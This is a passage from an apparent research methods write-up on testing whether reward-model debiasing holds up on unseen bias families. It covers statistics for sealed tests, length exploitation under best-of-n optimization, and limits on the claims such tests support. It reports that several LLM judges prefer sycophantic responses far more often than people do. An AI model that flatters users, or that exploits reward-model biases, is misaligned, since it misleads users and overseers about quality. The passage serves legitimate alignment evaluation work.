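For the sealed test, the team retrains the two selected configurations with five new seeds each, so that lucky runs from the selection stage don't count. It then opens the sealed families once and scores all ten models. The method gains 5 points on sycophancy and 1 on vagueness, for an average of 3.

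If gains vary between families with a standard deviation of 4 points, the average over two families has a standard error of 4/√2, or about 2.8. The 95% confidence interval for the average gain on new families runs from about −2.5 to 8.5, so the team hasn't established a 3-point gain on new families. More seeds or pairs wouldn't narrow this interval, because the calculation already excludes measurement error within each family. The team would need about eight sealed families for a 3-point gain to equal two standard errors, and 16 for a 2-point gain to do so.

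The team has to use the development families' spread of 4 points because two sealed results are too few to estimate the spread. A 95% interval calculated from only the two sealed gains, 5 and 1, would extend about 25 points in each direction. The estimate from the development families is also rough, since there are only four of them.

The team can be more confident in a narrower claim, that there is a gain on sycophancy and vagueness themselves. If scores vary by 2 points between seeds and the two models disagree on about 15% of the pairs, the standard error of the average gain on these two biases is about 1.5 points. The average gain of 3 points is then about two standard errors from zero.

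If the team changes its method after seeing these results, sycophancy and vagueness become development families, and the next test needs new families. The protocol takes 90 training runs. For methods that edit a finished reward model, such as CIRM and SteerRM, most of these runs would only be evaluations, but the final comparison should still cover several separately trained reward models.

### Testing the model after optimization

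A reward model that passes the sealed test can still fail when developers optimize a language model against it. Suppose the score is true quality plus 0.3 times length, with quality and length independent and both measured in standard deviations. Such a reward model agrees with true quality in about 91% of pairs. But with best-of-n sampling, the chosen response gets longer as n grows:

| Number of responses (n) | 2 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
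|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the chosen response, in standard deviations above average | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The team should therefore measure length, tone and the other known biases at several values of n, for both the debiased reward model and the tuned baseline. This takes little extra compute, because the team can score the same set of responses with both.

Reward models intended for reinforcement learning need a separate test for that use. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Debiasing can change those distances even if it doesn't change most rankings.

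Malik and colleagues similarly found that RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with best-of-n sampling results but were a less reliable guide to reinforcement learning. Performance could drop significantly when the reward model and the language model came from different model families. The team should therefore build both reward models on the same base model, which should match the language model the team will train.

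*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports much weaker correlations for benchmarks of personal preferences. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, its own benchmark reached 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, and two others ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. The comparison covered only six reward models, so none of these values can be reliably distinguished from zero. They give no reason to skip the test, though they don't show that benchmarks are useless.

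The judge in this test must have played no part in selection. Using a different language model isn't enough, because language models share many biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the more sycophantic response in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. Judges like these would penalize a method for removing sycophancy. GPT-4o also wrote the responses in that study, so it was judging its own writing. A team has a similar conflict if it uses one model both to write its development pairs and to judge its final results.

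The team can avoid the problem by using questions with verifiable answers where they exist. For everything else, it needs people to judge the responses without knowing which reward model was behind each one. Human judges have biases too, including a liking for lists, so the team should use their verdict alongside the direct measurements of bias. If the team tries several reward models at this stage and keeps the one whose language model did best, it has made another selection and needs another judge.

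### What to claim when some knowledge is unavoidable

All six families in the protocol are publicly known, and sealing cannot change that. Every test of robustness to unknown biases has a similar limit, because nobody can measure a bias without first describing it.

Automated searches reduce this dependence but don't end it. Ravuru and Srivastava's search of RewardBench 2 found length, formatting and apologetic refusals without instructions to look for them, but it could find only features that its candidate vocabulary can express. None of the 95 candidates was significant for the questions about following precise instructions, and the search alone can't establish whether those questions had no surface clues or only clues that the vocabulary can't express.

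This is a good reason to claim less, but it doesn't make all tests equally informative. How a bias entered the work determines what a good result supports:

| How the bias entered the work | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| The method received a description of it | The method reduces this bias when someone names it |
| The team tuned on it | The method reduces this bias for users who have labeled examples of it |
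| The team tuned on a related bias | The gain carries over within the family |
| The team knew of it but tuned only on other families | The gain carries over to this family, although the design may have anticipated it |
| Somebody described it after the team had fixed the method | The method reduces a bias its designers did not know about |

Strong evidence of the last kind may be easier to get than it sounds, because researchers keep finding new biases. For example, RRM dates from 2024, and in 2026 Fein and colleagues described reward models' sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models. Anyone who still has an RRM model from 2024 and its baseline could compare them on that bias. The tester should include every suitable bias described after the method's release, not only those where the method does well, so that the choice of biases doesn't become another form of selection.

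Claims about known biases can be useful without this extra evidence. Bharadwaj and colleagues named five biases and added training pairs in which the biased response is rejected. The average gap between how often reward models and people preferred the biased response fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, while overall performance on RewardBench held steady. A developer worried about those five biases can use that result without knowing whether it extends to other biases.
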